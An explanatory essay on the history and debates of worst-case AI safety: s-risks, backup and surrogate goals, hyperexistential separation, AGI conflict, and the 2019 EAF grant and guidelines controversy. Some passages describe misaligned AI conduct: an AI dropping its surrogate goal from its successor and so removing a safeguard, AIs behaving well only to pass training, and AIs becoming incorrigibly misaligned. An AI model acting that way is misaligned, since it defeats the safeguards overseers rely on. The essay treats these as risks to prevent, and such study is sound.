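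The public debate of September 2026 was also about extinction. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), it began when a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views. Many people learned for the first time that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, or sometimes far higher. These figures don't show how likely the same researchers think s-risks are. Someone who puts extinction at 20 per cent and accepts Christiano's ratio would put s-risks at 0.2 per cent, but they could hold the first estimate without accepting the ratio.

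The ratio could also change as researchers become more optimistic about alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of AI-caused extinction in January 2026 from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, roughly a sevenfold drop. If a researcher made the same change but kept their estimate for s-risks, a ratio of 100 would fall to about 14, and the threshold from 1,000 to about 140.

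Whether better control over AI should lower the estimate for s-risks depends on their cause. Such control would make it less likely that an uncontrolled system causes suffering as a by-product, but it would do nothing about an AI that faithfully obeys a cruel person. In an online discussion of how likely s-risks are, one participant said he was particularly worried about an AI obeying a cruel person, since people without empathy may be overrepresented among the powerful. He said the field had no consensus, but that s-risks were commonly seen as very unlikely compared with both extinction and successful alignment. He thought they were somewhat neglected as a result.

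### Doubts about the proposals

Some of the sharpest criticism of the early proposals came from Gloor. In a comment under Baumann's *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, he said that he had suggested the ideas in the 2016 report, and that he now considered most of them inapplicable and "way too 'clumsy'" compared to the most promising alignment approaches. He disliked many of the ideas in Baumann's post on focus areas for similar reasons.

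Backup goals may illustrate the kind of difficulty Gloor had in mind, though he did not go through the ideas one by one. The proposal treats an AI's goal as a separate part that engineers can install and later replace with a simpler one. Current AI systems acquire their tendencies through training instead of having goals written into them by developers, so there is no obvious place to put a second goal or the switch that would activate it.

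He tentatively preferred research on bargaining and threats, including the decision theory behind them, and on ideas such as surrogate goals. He also favoured work on using AI safely for a "pivotal act", a decisive step that makes the world safer, without first giving the AI a full description of human values. He thought a lot of work remained just to identify which questions mattered, and invited people who understood alignment well to get in touch.

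Even surrogate goals have a technical problem, which Yudkowsky described in 2017 for a very similar idea. The idea was to add a second term, W, to V, an AI's representation of human values. Under W, the worst possible event is that someone writes a certain meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper. If an error then reversed the AI's goals, it would fill the universe with such pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Anyone who wanted to extort the AI would also threaten to write the string.

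However, a capable AI might work out that nobody would ever write the string if the AI did not care about it. The easiest way to prevent the event would then be to leave W out of its successor, which would remove the protection. Yudkowsky suggested choosing an event that would happen at least once anyway, so that the AI keeps a reason to care about it, and giving W a low enough weight that the AI spends little effort on prevention. He thought a deeper solution for early systems was never to give them a full representation of human values, especially of what people consider worse than death.

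In a later post addressed to alignment researchers, Gloor explained why useful proposals had been hard to find. Researchers who aim to do good usually start with a known problem and look for a way to fix it. He and his colleagues had started with a kind of outcome that would be overridingly bad by their values, then looked for ways it might happen. He acknowledged that people who deliberately search for reasons to expect a disaster may overestimate its likelihood. They also have to predict what happens after advanced AI arrives, which is harder than predicting its arrival. He saw "only the most brittle of reasons" for thinking anyone could do this well enough to make a difference.

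Gloor still thought the work could become tractable. An AI with stable goals will pursue them in many circumstances, so someone who can influence those goals does not need to forecast every circumstance. Influencing an AI's goals requires a detailed understanding of how AI systems work and how developers train them. Gloor thought people who worked on s-risks knew much less about this than alignment researchers did, although CLR had begun working with language models.

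His doubts are good evidence that some of the proposals were weak, because he shared the ethics behind them and had good reason to want them to succeed. They are weaker evidence about why other people did not take up the work. An alignment researcher who had never read the 2016 report cannot have rejected it for being clumsy. One who had read it and disliked it could still have worked on bargaining or threats, as Gloor hoped some would.

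### Whether alignment already covers the work

Baumann accepted that an aligned AI might, on balance, be less likely to cause s-risks than a misaligned one. But he argued that it would be "a striking coincidence" if alignment work were also the most effective way to reduce s-risks. He also did not expect worst-case safety to be the best way to achieve alignment.

A commenter replied with a comparison to search engines. Google uses the same algorithms to find pages about completely unrelated topics, and this is not a striking coincidence. In computer science, a method that sorts numbers will often sort words too. Methods for making an AI do what people want might likewise serve any purpose, including preventing suffering.

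The comparison shows that the same tools can serve both aims, but not that people will use them for both. A search engine that handles common queries well may still fail on rare ones until somebody checks, and s-risks would be among the rarest failures of an AI system. Baumann similarly granted that the two kinds of work would be nearly identical if people aligned AI with the goal of reducing s-risks, but he expected them to align it with human values or some economic goal instead. He also conceded that the remaining problem might then be which goals people choose, rather than a technical one.

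Gloor agreed with the commenter that the coincidence was not obviously striking. If most of the danger came from misaligned AI, he wrote, people trying to reduce s-risks should work on the top priorities in alignment. But he thought most of the expected harm came from near misses, which would not arise if nobody had tried to align AI. Yudkowsky's point about V partly supports him, because the better an AI represents what people value, the more easily an error can produce the opposite or an extortionist can use it as a threat.

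Baumann was not convinced that alignment efforts make things worse. A completely misaligned AI could also create suffering as a by-product, or get into conflicts with other AIs. Some designs between full alignment and none may be near misses, which are much more dangerous than either, but there may be safer ones too. It was not obvious to him that alignment research makes near misses more likely. Even if it did, some alignment work was already under way, and he was unsure whether more of it would make them more or less likely.

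Gloor later thought that the effect of additional alignment work on s-risks was hard to determine, and therefore probably smaller than the effect of measures aimed directly at s-risks. He also expected AI companies to try to align their systems in any case. He proposed combining alignment research with precautions against the worst failures, so that the two together would reduce s-risks whatever the effect of the alignment research turned out to be.

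The most detailed argument that alignment would leave some problems unsolved concerns conflict between AGIs, systems with general abilities comparable to or greater than a human's. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni discuss this in their series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* An intent-aligned AGI tries to do what its overseers want. In *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), one part of the series, they ask whether two such systems could still end up in a conflict that their overseers would have rejected on reflection.

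They think AGIs that are trying to serve their overseers could still come into conflict if two things go wrong. First, an AGI would have to lack a skill it needs for cooperation, or misunderstand what its overseer would want in a dispute. Second, consulting the overseer would have to fail to prevent the conflict. For example, two AGIs might each commit irrevocably to a hard bargaining position before either overseer realised what was at stake.

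Clifton and colleagues also argue that developers could make conflict less likely without solving alignment. If developers train two AIs together and keep whichever earns the higher reward, each AI can gain by lowering the other's reward, and might come to want to harm its rivals in general. Developers can remove this incentive by not making the rewards competitive, even if they cannot predict what else the AIs will want. The argument assumes that the AIs are not yet pursuing other goals while behaving well only to get through training. If they were, the rewards would reveal much less about their goals and change those goals much less.

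A good objection to doing this work now is that, if alignment succeeds, AI assistants could probably do the same research much faster than people can today. Christiano had a similar worry in 2017. The best direct measure he could think of was to make civilisation less vulnerable to extortion, but he considered this much less urgent than alignment because people could deal with it later unless alignment failed. Clifton and colleagues take the objection seriously and recommend leaving aside questions that can wait. They still want some work done early, because AIs might lock in bad commitments before anyone asks them for help, or become incorrigibly misaligned before they can contribute much to research. They accept that alignment might still be the better way to reduce conflict, and ask only that some AI safety work focus on conflict.

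### Baumann on tractability and neglect

Like Gloor in 2016, Baumann thought that ruling out a few terrible outcomes was probably somewhat easier than achieving alignment. He was unsure how much easier, because the main difficulty might be getting any reliable guarantee about an advanced AI's behaviour. In that case, a modest guarantee could be nearly as hard to get as an ambitious one.

He also considered reasons to doubt that anyone can do useful AI safety work in advance. Advanced AI might be far off, or a new way of building it might make early research obsolete. He expected a gradual transition involving many actors, which might leave any single group with little influence over the result. But these problems affect alignment work equally, so he concluded that worst-case safety was still at least as tractable as alignment.

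This conflicts with Christiano's guess that the available interventions were ten times less effective. Part of the difference is that Baumann compared the two aims, while Christiano compared what people could do about them. A less ambitious aim can still be harder to work towards if nobody has a good method. Gloor's doubts about the early proposals support Christiano's guess, at least for the methods that existed in 2018.

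Baumann also argued that worst-case safety was neglected. Few people worked on AI safety at all, and most of them worked on alignment, so he expected that some easy discoveries in worst-case safety had yet to be made. He warned against judging neglect only by how many people work on a problem today, since a problem that will soon attract a lot of money and talent is not really neglected. He expected commercial incentives to bring such resources to alignment but not to worst-case safety, which he doubted would ever become mainstream. He called this bad news, but thought it meant that one extra person could make an unusually large difference.

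The market argument applies to some of the proposals better than others. A company has little to gain from a system that detects suffering in an AI's worker programs, but it might well pay for an AI agent that is hard to blackmail and can settle disputes without a damaging fight, since customers would want such an agent to negotiate for them. The research on bargaining and threats that Gloor came to prefer therefore has better commercial prospects than most of what he proposed in 2016.

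## The view that fail-safe work needs no suffering-focused premise

The founders of worst-case AI safety argued that people can support fail-safe measures without giving suffering special priority, because nearly everyone already thinks vast suffering is bad. If they were right, an alignment researcher could reject all their views on happiness and extinction and still help build the safeguards. Similarly, a company that doesn't care about s-risks at all could still pay for an AI agent that resists blackmail.

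### The shared-values argument

Gloor, Daniel, Sotala and Baumann each gave part of the argument between 2016 and 2020. Put together, it has four steps:

1. Every plausible moral view counts suffering as bad, other things being equal, so preventing vast amounts of it is good.
2. Avoiding a few terrible outcomes is easier than reaching one ideal outcome.
3. Fail-safe measures make terrible outcomes less likely and do little to hinder what people with other views want.
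4. People with many different moral views can therefore back fail-safe measures.

Daniel stated the moral premise in his 2017 talk: "All plausible value systems agree that suffering, all else being equal, is undesirable." A participant in the LessWrong discussion of the talk added that people don't need to be negative utilitarians, or any kind of utilitarian, to think astronomical suffering would be terrible.

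Sotala and Gloor checked the premise against a range of moral theories. Traditional utilitarians want as little suffering as possible, other things being equal. People who care about rights can object that a mind in inescapable agony has lost any meaningful autonomy. People who value satisfied preferences or human flourishing will find little of either in a hellish future. Prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, have a reason to help the worst-off minds first. Sotala and Gloor also mention a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated conditions such as depending on a feeding tube as worse than death. If a person's life can be worse than death, a civilisation's future might also be worse than extinction.

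The words "all else being equal" matter, however, because a traditional utilitarian might accept astronomical suffering for the sake of even more happiness. According to Sotala and Gloor, such a person would reject a future under all circumstances only if unhappy lives outnumbered happy ones among everyone who will ever live.

The claim that terrible outcomes are easier to avoid concerns engineering more than ethics. Gloor's reason was that a utopia needs many things to go right at once. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds in its guide that preventing s-risks may only require rough control over an AI's preferences, such as making sure it never develops a desire for revenge. But the Center also sets the condition that the problem must be difficult or obscure enough that other researchers would not solve it anyway. Ease can also be misleading, because a very improbable outcome is easy to avoid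 but avoiding it does little good.

Gloor's 2016 report gives a stronger and a weaker version of the conclusion. In the abstract, he writes of a broad consensus that avoiding vast suffering is "an ethical priority". At the end, he says only that people with virtually any other values would find fail-safe measures positive or at worst "unobjectionable". The four steps support the weaker version, but they do not show that anyone outside suffering-focused ethics should prioritize the work.

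### Acceptable work and priorities

Daniel drew this distinction in his talk at a conference on effective altruism. He told the audience that they were probably asking whether preventing s-risks was the most good they could do, not just whether it was good, since many things are good.

He warned against answering yes on the grounds that s-risks are the worst risks and the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks. By his definition, s-risks are the worst in how many beings they affect and how badly. But a risk can be the worst in that sense and still be too unlikely, too hard to reduce or too well covered by others to deserve additional funding.

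The table illustrates the distinction with invented scores, from 0 to 10, for the good that holders of three different moral views might expect from three ways of spending the same budget. The scores are comparable only within a row.

| Moral view | Preventing pandemics | Alignment | Fail-safe measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional utilitarianism, expecting a good future | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Priority to people already alive | 10 | 8 | 3 |
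| Suffering-focused ethics | 0 | 4 | 10 |

Fail-safe measures score above zero in every row, so all three people can call them acceptable. But if each person funds only their highest-scoring option, the utilitarian funds alignment, the person who puts living people first funds pandemic prevention, and only the suffering-focused person funds fail-safe measures. A founder who asked the other two for their opinion would hear that they approve of fail-safe measures, and might wrongly expect them to fund the work.

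Daniel thought the facts about probability would narrow this gap. He argued that s-risks were not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI, because they require only technology that people worried about AI already expect. If he is right and Christiano's guess of a hundredfold difference is wrong, the utilitarian should give fail-safe measures a higher score. Daniel still did not expect to convince everyone, and he foresaw a community in which some people work on extinction and others on s-risks.

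In *Common ground for longtermists*, Baumann (2020), who named worst-case AI safety, looked for work that almost all longtermists, people who give high priority to improving the long-term future, could agree on. He suggested encouraging concern for all sentient beings, avoiding wars between great powers, examining powerful technologies carefully before anyone builds them, and improving political systems. Most of this work is outside technical research. He included AI safety and governance as an example of care with new technology, but did not list backup goals, tripwires or other fail-safe designs. He did not claim that the list was complete, so he may not have thought these designs divisive.

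He also limited the common ground to futures in which civilisation survives. People who want a flourishing future can usually accept work against s-risks, but not everyone with a suffering-focused view accepts work against extinction. Baumann mentions reasons to accept it. Preventing nuclear war could make world politics more stable, and if humanity died out, an alien civilisation with worse values might settle the same part of space. An alignment researcher who is asked to support fail-safe measures could reasonably ask what suffering-focused colleagues would support in return.

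### When a safeguard costs other people something

The claim that fail-safe measures do little to hinder other people's aims is the weakest of the four steps, because some precautions against suffering would sacrifice part of a good future. In an extreme example from Sotala and Gloor, an AI that maximises happiness can immediately launch robots that feel pain, or first spend a year designing robots that do not. One of Bostrom's estimates is that every second of delay in settling space loses 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives, so a year's delay would lose roughly 3 × 10<sup>21</sup>. An AI that took the estimate literally might well launch the robots that suffer.

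In a footnote to his 2016 report, Gloor imagined an AI that values happiness but also cooperates with people who want to reduce suffering. He guessed that it might avoid most by-product suffering while giving up perhaps no more than 15 per cent of the happy minds it would otherwise have simulated. Gloor considered this a fairly small sacrifice, but a traditional utilitarian may not. Suppose that without precautions against suffering, the AI would produce 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, a balance of 95. With the precautions, it would produce 85 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, a balance of 84. The utilitarian would judge the second future worse and would need another reason, such as a bargain, to accept the precautions.

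A safeguard that takes effect only after alignment has failed seems to give up much less, since the best future is already lost by then. But people with different values have to agree in advance on what counts as failure, as Gloor recognised when he proposed backup goals.

A numerical example shows why agreement could be hard. Suppose everyone values the future produced by a sound main goal at 100 and the future produced by the modest backup goal at 10. A utilitarian values the future produced by a flawed main goal at −100, and a suffering-focused person values it at −10,000. The developers test the AI and estimate the probability that its main goal is flawed. The utilitarian wants the AI to switch to the backup goal if that probability is above 45 per cent, because at 45 per cent the main goal has an expected value of 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100 = 10, the same as the backup. By the same calculation,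 the suffering-focused person wants it to switch above about 0.9 per cent.

If the tests put the probability at 10 per cent, the suffering-focused person thinks that switching to the backup goal averts an unacceptable danger, while the utilitarian thinks it gives up a future that would probably have been wonderful. Both might have welcomed the idea of a backup goal before anyone chose a threshold.

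Another possible drawback of fail-safe work is that it could speed up AI development. Gloor warned that research on controlling a dangerous type of AI must not hasten the development of that type, or of AI in general. Nearly everyone who worries about AI would object to a safeguard that had this effect.

Sotala and Gloor responded to conflicts of this kind by looking for measures that avoid them. Everyone has a reason to support a measure that lowers the risk of either extinction or astronomical suffering without raising the other. Limiting the programme to such measures would make it easier to accept but leave fewer measures to choose from.

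### What could make it a priority for others

Someone who puts alignment first might still spend a little on fail-safe measures, because the last dollar spent on a well-funded problem usually does less good than the first dollar spent on a neglected one. Suppose the utilitarian in the table has 100 million dollars. The last million spent on alignment might add 0.03 points, while the first million spent on fail-safe measures might add 0.1, because researchers have not yet made the easy discoveries there. Moving that million to fail-safe measures would do more good by the utilitarian's own standard, and alignment would still receive 99 per cent of the money.

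This reasoning is less persuasive for measures that already appeal to many people. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that reducing political polarisation may also reduce s-risks, but that many people already work on it for other reasons, so it is less neglected than it might appear. The same could be true of a safeguard that people of every moral view like. The founders therefore needed measures that others would approve of but had not thought of or would not bother to develop.

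Uncertainty about ethics could be another reason. People unsure which moral view is right might choose work that is good on all the plausible ones. The Center suggests that reducing s-risks could be their best choice even if it is not the top priority on the view they find most convincing, because moral views agree more about severe suffering than about what makes life good. In the table, however, alignment is also good on every view, and it scores far above fail-safe measures on two of the three. The Center would probably say the table overrates alignment. It does not consider alignment work robustly good for reducing s-risks, since such work could lead to near misses or give malevolent people control over a powerful AI.

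Moral uncertainty can also count in favour of preventing extinction. The Center credits the philosopher William MacAskill with the argument that if humanity survives, people can keep thinking about ethics and later act on what they learn. It replies that humans have usually lost control in futures with s-risks, so those futures would also end the chance to act on new insights. Even if people stayed in control, they might settle distant stars before they had thought enough, and then be too far apart to coordinate.

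People who disagree about ethics can also trade. The Center describes one group that lobbies governments against space exploration to prevent suffering, and another that lobbies for it to build a galactic civilisation. To the extent that their efforts cancel out, both groups waste their money, and both would gain from a plan that gave each more of what it wanted. Christiano's 2017 proposal that everyone spend a little time on s-risks was a bargain of this kind.

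Gloor later appealed to alignment researchers with an argument that combined trade and comparative advantage. He asked people concerned with the long-term future to treat their work as a shared portfolio and sometimes help with each other's priorities if they had the right skills. Alignment researchers knew more than s-risk specialists about how AI systems work, so they might be able to improve a safeguard in a few days, while a suffering-focused philosopher would first need years of training.

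He was mainly addressing researchers who enjoy thinking about how the future as a whole might unfold. He hoped they would watch for promising interventions and contact him or a colleague at the Center on Long-Term Risk. He wrote that anyone who already had concrete ideas about s-risks almost certainly had an advantage in pursuing them, and should not assume that existing researchers were already covering everything. His own suggestions included training early AI systems to reason only about the near term, and preventing AIs from developing traits like those of malevolent people.

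Several of Gloor's reasons do not require suffering-focused ethics. Some apply to researchers who are undecided about their values, or who follow the rule of helping people with different values whenever they can do a great deal of good with little sacrifice. He also compared people who hope for a universe full of happy lives to parents who want a large family. Such parents ought to take sensible precautions against having a child whose life will predictably be miserable. This comparison may be the most persuasive for an upside-focused researcher, because it makes precautions part of pursuing a good future responsibly. But it justifies only reasonable precautions, which a researcher could take without making s-risks a priority. Gloor accepted that moral views on which s-risks are not a main priority can be defensible.

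### Hyperexistential separation

Yudkowsky makes the best case for a safeguard against the worst outcomes that does not rely on the idea that suffering matters more than happiness. His principle of hyperexistential separation is that the design of an advanced AI should be far from any design that would lead to something worse than quick extinction. Two designs are close if a small change turns one into the other. For example, a calculator that answers 34 for 17 + 17 is very close to one that answers −34. Similarly, an AI with a complete description of what people value is very close to one that pursues the opposite.

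Engineers do not usually worry that a calculator's design is close to one that gives the wrong sign, and just try to prevent the errors that would cause this. Yudkowsky thinks preventing errors is probably also the best anyone can do about extinction. An AI powerful enough to save the world could also destroy it if someone removed its internal limits, so every useful design is close to a deadly one. Far fewer designs would lead to outcomes worse than extinction, so designers can keep well away from them. Designers will make mistakes, and a mistake is most likely to produce something close to the intended design. If no nearby design would lead to an outcome worse than extinction, an ordinary mistake should not cause one.

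To accept this reasoning, someone only has to believe that some outcomes are worse than death and bad enough that even a tiny probability of them is worth reducing. If the precaution takes little effort away from alignment work, it can be worthwhile even for someone far below the 1,000-fold threshold that follows from Christiano's estimates.

Yudkowsky mainly recommends building early systems that carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those their operators have approved. If an error reversed such a system's goal, the system could still do enormous damage, but it would have no information directing it towards the very worst outcomes. When a system has to learn from examples labelled by people, he suggests using the same label for death and everything worse. A system with a reversed goal would then seek outcomes with that label without preferring the worst among them.

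Errors of this kind have already occurred. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a 2019 experiment at OpenAI in which a bug caused a language model to maximise outputs that people rated poorly, when researchers had wanted it to minimise them. Little was at stake, but the model had learned from human ratings what people disliked, and the reversed objective led it to produce such outputs.

One reader of Yudkowsky's article pointed out that an AI that treats death and worse fates alike would have no basis for choosing between them if it had to cause one. It would also refuse to help a severely ill person who begged to die. Another reader doubted that a system could learn what people value without learning what they hate, because finding out whether someone values freedom from pain requires comparing it with being in pain. This reader asked whether the system should avoid producing information about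 what people hate, or produce it but not be allowed to store it.

The second reader's doubt is more serious for current AI systems, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, including descriptions of torture. Knowing about torture is less dangerous than having a goal that refers to it, and Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with goals. But developers do not write down the goals of these systems, so they cannot easily check what the goals refer to. Even a limited task can have a terrible opposite. If an AI's only goal is to relieve patients' pain, the reverse of that goal is to cause pain. The principle also offers little protection against suffering that an AI causes as a by-product or that a cruel person orders it to cause.

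The principle restricts researchers who hope to teach an early AI everything people value, because Yudkowsky thinks they should not attempt this with the first systems. In an online discussion, one participant argued that researchers need not give up much by following it. If alignment is fairly easy, several approaches may work, and researchers can choose the one that stays furthest from the worst outcomes. If it is too hard to allow such a choice, a catastrophe is likely anyway, and they can at least avoid desperate measures that would be unusually bad if they failed. Another participant replied that few alignment researchers were working on giving AI a complete description of human values. If so, the precaution would be easy to adopt but would change little about their work.

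### Fears about who will control AI

Some people have recently warned of outcomes worse than extinction because they fear what powerful humans would do with an obedient AI. One of them was replying to Bostrom, who had compared three possibilities: people go on living and dying as they do now, AI gives everyone a long life, or AI kills everyone. The commenter objected that Bostrom had left out a fourth, in which a powerful few align AI to themselves and keep large numbers of other people in permanent servitude. The commenter considered this a typical near miss and thought it was becoming more likely by the day.

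Another participant was less pessimistic, arguing that the rich will have no economic reason to keep servants once machines do everything better than people. They imagined a ruler who gives everyone eternal life in luxury and has them brainwashed to express gratitude, which would be far from ideal but arguably much better than the present world of death and suffering. The commenter answered that powerful people also want to feel dominant, and that this had often turned ugly in the past.

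Neither had to claim that suffering matters more than happiness, since almost everyone opposes slavery. Another participant in the discussion suggested that s-risks could enter mainstream debate if people imagined their political enemies winning forever.

Addressing these fears requires different measures from the ones Gloor and Yudkowsky proposed. An AI that obeys a tyrant has not malfunctioned, so a backup goal might never take effect. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends stronger security and internal checks and balances at AI laboratories to keep malevolent people from gaining control of their systems. Baumann also sees common ground in efforts to keep such people out of power and to prevent a permanent dictatorship. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page now describes the organisation's goal as addressing "worst-case risks" from advanced AI. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship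 could endorse that goal as readily as someone with a suffering-focused ethics.

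## The 2019 grant and the paired communication guidelines

In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) tried to act on the idea that people with different values could agree about preventing s-risks. It held a workshop for AI researchers, accepted a million dollars from a foundation that had doubts about EAF's work, and asked suffering-focused writers to be more careful about how they described the future. In response, several organisations concerned with the long-term future endorsed a request to write more about the suffering that future might contain. Some suffering-focused writers thought their side had given up too much.

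### From moral advocacy to research

According to EAF, people focused on s-risks and people focused on extinction collaborated little until 2018, although their philosophical views overlapped and both worried about AI. EAF believed its work on s-risks had received less attention as a result. Geographic distance may have contributed, as well as ethical differences, since EAF was based in Switzerland and then Berlin, while many of the people it hoped to reach worked in Oxford or California. In late 2019, EAF moved to London, partly to work more closely with researchers there and in Oxford.

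EAF had repeatedly asked people outside its circle for feedback, and in response it decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research on how to reduce s-risks. It encouraged others working on s-risks to do the same. This partly addressed Christiano's 2017 worry that suffering-focused people would have a stronger incentive to spread their moral views. EAF said it considered the research more pressing anyway, so the feedback may only have hastened a change it already favoured.

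In May 2019 EAF held a two-and-a-half-day workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area called "Preventing disvalue from AI". The 21 participants worked on AI safety and AI strategy. Some came from the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, and others from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Philosophers use "disvalue" for whatever makes an outcome bad, so the word includes suffering without singling it out. EAF ran two other workshops on the same subject that year, in Berlin and near London, and called both "S-risk research workshop". It may have chosen the more neutral title with its Californian guests in mind.

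Participants rated the content 4.3 out of 5 on average and judged attending to be about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. EAF averaged the judgements of value with a weighted geometric mean, which limits the influence of a single very high answer. For example, if four equally weighted answers were 1, 2, 8 and 16, the ordinary average would be 6.75 and the geometric mean would be 4.

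EAF collected these ratings itself, from people who had chosen to spend more than two days on the subject. The ratings don't cover researchers who were not interested, and people can enjoy a workshop without changing what they work on. EAF did report that several researchers became more involved in relevant work after its workshops. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* credits conversations at one of the 2019 workshops with inspiring a game theory paper by Adrian Hutter of Google in Zurich.

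The attendance is still evidence that suffering-focused origins did not keep everyone away, but EAF had help with the invitations. Knutsson (2019) quotes a message in which Stefan Torges, one of EAF's two directors, says that "Nick" had invited a number of people to a research retreat in May, presumably this workshop. "Nick" was almost certainly Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who was also investigating a possible grant to EAF. Some guests may have come because they trusted Beckstead, regardless of what they thought of EAF.

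### The grant from Open Philanthropy

Beckstead worked for a large foundation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In July 2019 the foundation recommended a grant of $1,000,000 over two years to support EAF's general operations and some of its research. EAF's 2020 budget was $994,000, so one year's share of the grant equaled about half of it.

Open Philanthropy explained its decision on a public page, *Effective Altruism Foundation*, which lists Beckstead and his colleague Claire Zabel as the grant's investigators. It wrote that it shared the value of preventing suffering, but thought that the "speculative and suffering-focused nature of this work" required careful communication, and that the work could otherwise be counterproductive. It had therefore "felt ambivalent about EAF's work to date", though it felt unambiguously positive about some projects.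 A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to put "greater emphasis on shared objectives between different value systems".

Few funders have said as openly as Open Philanthropy that a group's focus on suffering made them hesitate. Its explanation only partly supports the view that the field's origins were an obstacle. It called the research "speculative", a doubt a funder could have about work with any ethical background. Its stated worry was about how EAF communicated, which EAF could change without giving up its values.

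Open Philanthropy classed the grant as support for the effective altruism community rather than as AI safety research, so the grant is weak evidence that the foundation thought backup goals or research on bargaining deserved a million dollars. The grant does show that emphasising shared values could help persuade a hesitant funder.

### What each side asked of its writers

EAF began writing its communication guidelines in March 2019, four months before the grant. Beckstead (2019) responded with a companion document, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*. In it, he asked people who write about the long-term future from other moral perspectives to pay more attention to the concerns of suffering-focused readers. The table compares his version of 3 July with EAF's version of 10 September.

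| Subject | EAF's requests to suffering-focused writers | Beckstead's requests to other writers |
|---|---|---|
| The long-term future | Write about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall | Acknowledge that the future could contain great suffering even if humanity avoids extinction |
| Moral disagreement | Include some of the best arguments against suffering-focused views and, if appropriate, mention that effective altruists widely accept them | Point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject, such as the high value of creating many happy generations |
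| Severe suffering | Describe it vividly only where the argument requires it, and add context | Where appropriate, discuss ways to prevent it |
| Cooperation | Promote compromise, and consider acknowledging that preventing extinction is another way to improve the future | Mention moral uncertainty, trade between people with different values, and the danger of acting alone |
| Feedback | Consider asking people with different views, and Vollmer or Gloor | For major works, consider asking someone who knows the s-risk perspective, such as Vollmer or Gloor |
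| Honesty | Do not lie or distort your views, and put honesty before cooperation | Put promoting the truth before cooperation |

EAF's requests covered every kind of public communication, including personal blogs, social media and scholarly publications. Vollmer and colleagues asked writers to consider whether their least sophisticated reader might conclude that causing extinction was a good idea, and how ideas change as people repeat them. They asked authors to reconsider publishing texts that were mainly about such ideas. Authors could still send drafts privately to other researchers, which EAF said had worked well for raising awareness of s-risks.

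Vollmer and colleagues also applied the shared-values argument to wording. They thought that, when writing about suffering in the near term, a framing such as "everyone agrees suffering is bad" might be more cooperative and more convincing than mentioning suffering-focused views. This would change the presentation but not the writer's values. For the long-term future, EAF asked for a larger change, from arguing about how good or bad the future will be to working out practical ways of preventing the worst outcomes.

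Beckstead gave examples of how the future could go wrong even without extinction. Flawed cultures might leave a lasting legacy, alignment might fail in some way, AI systems might come into conflict, or a single world power might follow bad principles. He asked writers not to give the impression that caring about the long-term future means only preventing extinction. He also recommended four texts from EAF's circle, including Daniel's talk on s-risks and Sotala and Gloor's paper.

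Beckstead's request most relevant to worst-case AI safety was to highlight ideas for preventing astronomical harms, such as "approaches to AI alignment that are optimized for reducing harm". He put it in bold because it was especially important to EAF, but he recommended it only to writers who felt comfortable with it, thought it might help, had an audience open to unusual ideas, and also followed EAF's guidelines. No other request in his document had so many conditions, so this one may have done little to bring worst-case safety to a wider audience.

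Open Philanthropy endorsed Beckstead's guidelines, as did MIRI, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Center for Applied Rationality. The four individual endorsers were Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Shulman. Ord had criticised negative utilitarianism in 2013, and Shulman had taken part in the 2017 discussion of s-risks. MIRI was the only alignment research group to endorse the guidelines, and no AI company did. One of Torges's messages suggests that the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, had reservations about endorsing them because it was an academic body. The endorsers agreed to recommendations about how to write, but did not commit to funding or doing research on s-risks.

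The honesty clauses are similar but protect the two groups of writers differently. Beckstead told his readers not to discuss ideas they considered too implausible, cite work that did not deserve it, or support proposals they found unpromising, so someone who thinks s-risks are extremely unlikely could leave them out in good conscience. EAF told its readers that they could mention opposing views without endorsing them. But to follow its main request, writers who believe the future will probably be bad had to keep quiet about that central belief. They could do so without lying, and EAF permitted them to be honest if they did discuss it.

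### Knutsson's accusation

Torges sent both sets of guidelines to Simon Knutsson on 18 July 2019. Knutsson, a former FRI researcher, was then a doctoral student in Stockholm, and his paper on the world destruction argument was about to appear in a journal. He objected to the guidelines and asked FRI to remove him from its website. In October he published an essay alleging that people were using money and influence to suppress pessimistic views in ethics.

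The timing is central to Knutsson's case. EAF received a million dollars in the same month that Torges sent him the guidelines, and Beckstead, one of the grant's investigators, had written one of the two sets. Beckstead had argued in his doctoral thesis that the expected value of the future is astronomically great if humanity may survive for a very long time. EAF was now asking people not to promote nearly the opposite view, and suggested that they cite Beckstead's thesis and works by several of his colleagues. Knutsson writes that a conversation with an EAF manager gave him the impression that EAF might not have received the grant without the guidelines. He asks whether one function of the grant was to silence certain pessimistic views.

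He understood the guidelines to bind anyone EAF employed or funded. By then EAF neither employed nor funded him, but he says he learned that he could probably get funding in future if he followed the guidelines. He thought it wrong to ask this of university researchers, whose work depends on the freedom to pursue ideas and test them against each other.

Knutsson also describes three cases in which EAF's directors contacted people, or considered doing so, about what they said in public:

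- A philosophy professor planned a seminar arguing that it is not unreasonable to think human extinction would be good overall. Torges contacted the professor after hearing about it from Knutsson, who does not know what Torges said.
- Someone quoted Knutsson's paper in a forum post about whether utilitarians should want to replace humanity with happier beings. Vollmer, EAF's other director, had spoken to the author beforehand. He told Knutsson that he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing.
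- Torges asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper, which the journal had already accepted. Knutsson refused, and Torges did not pursue it.

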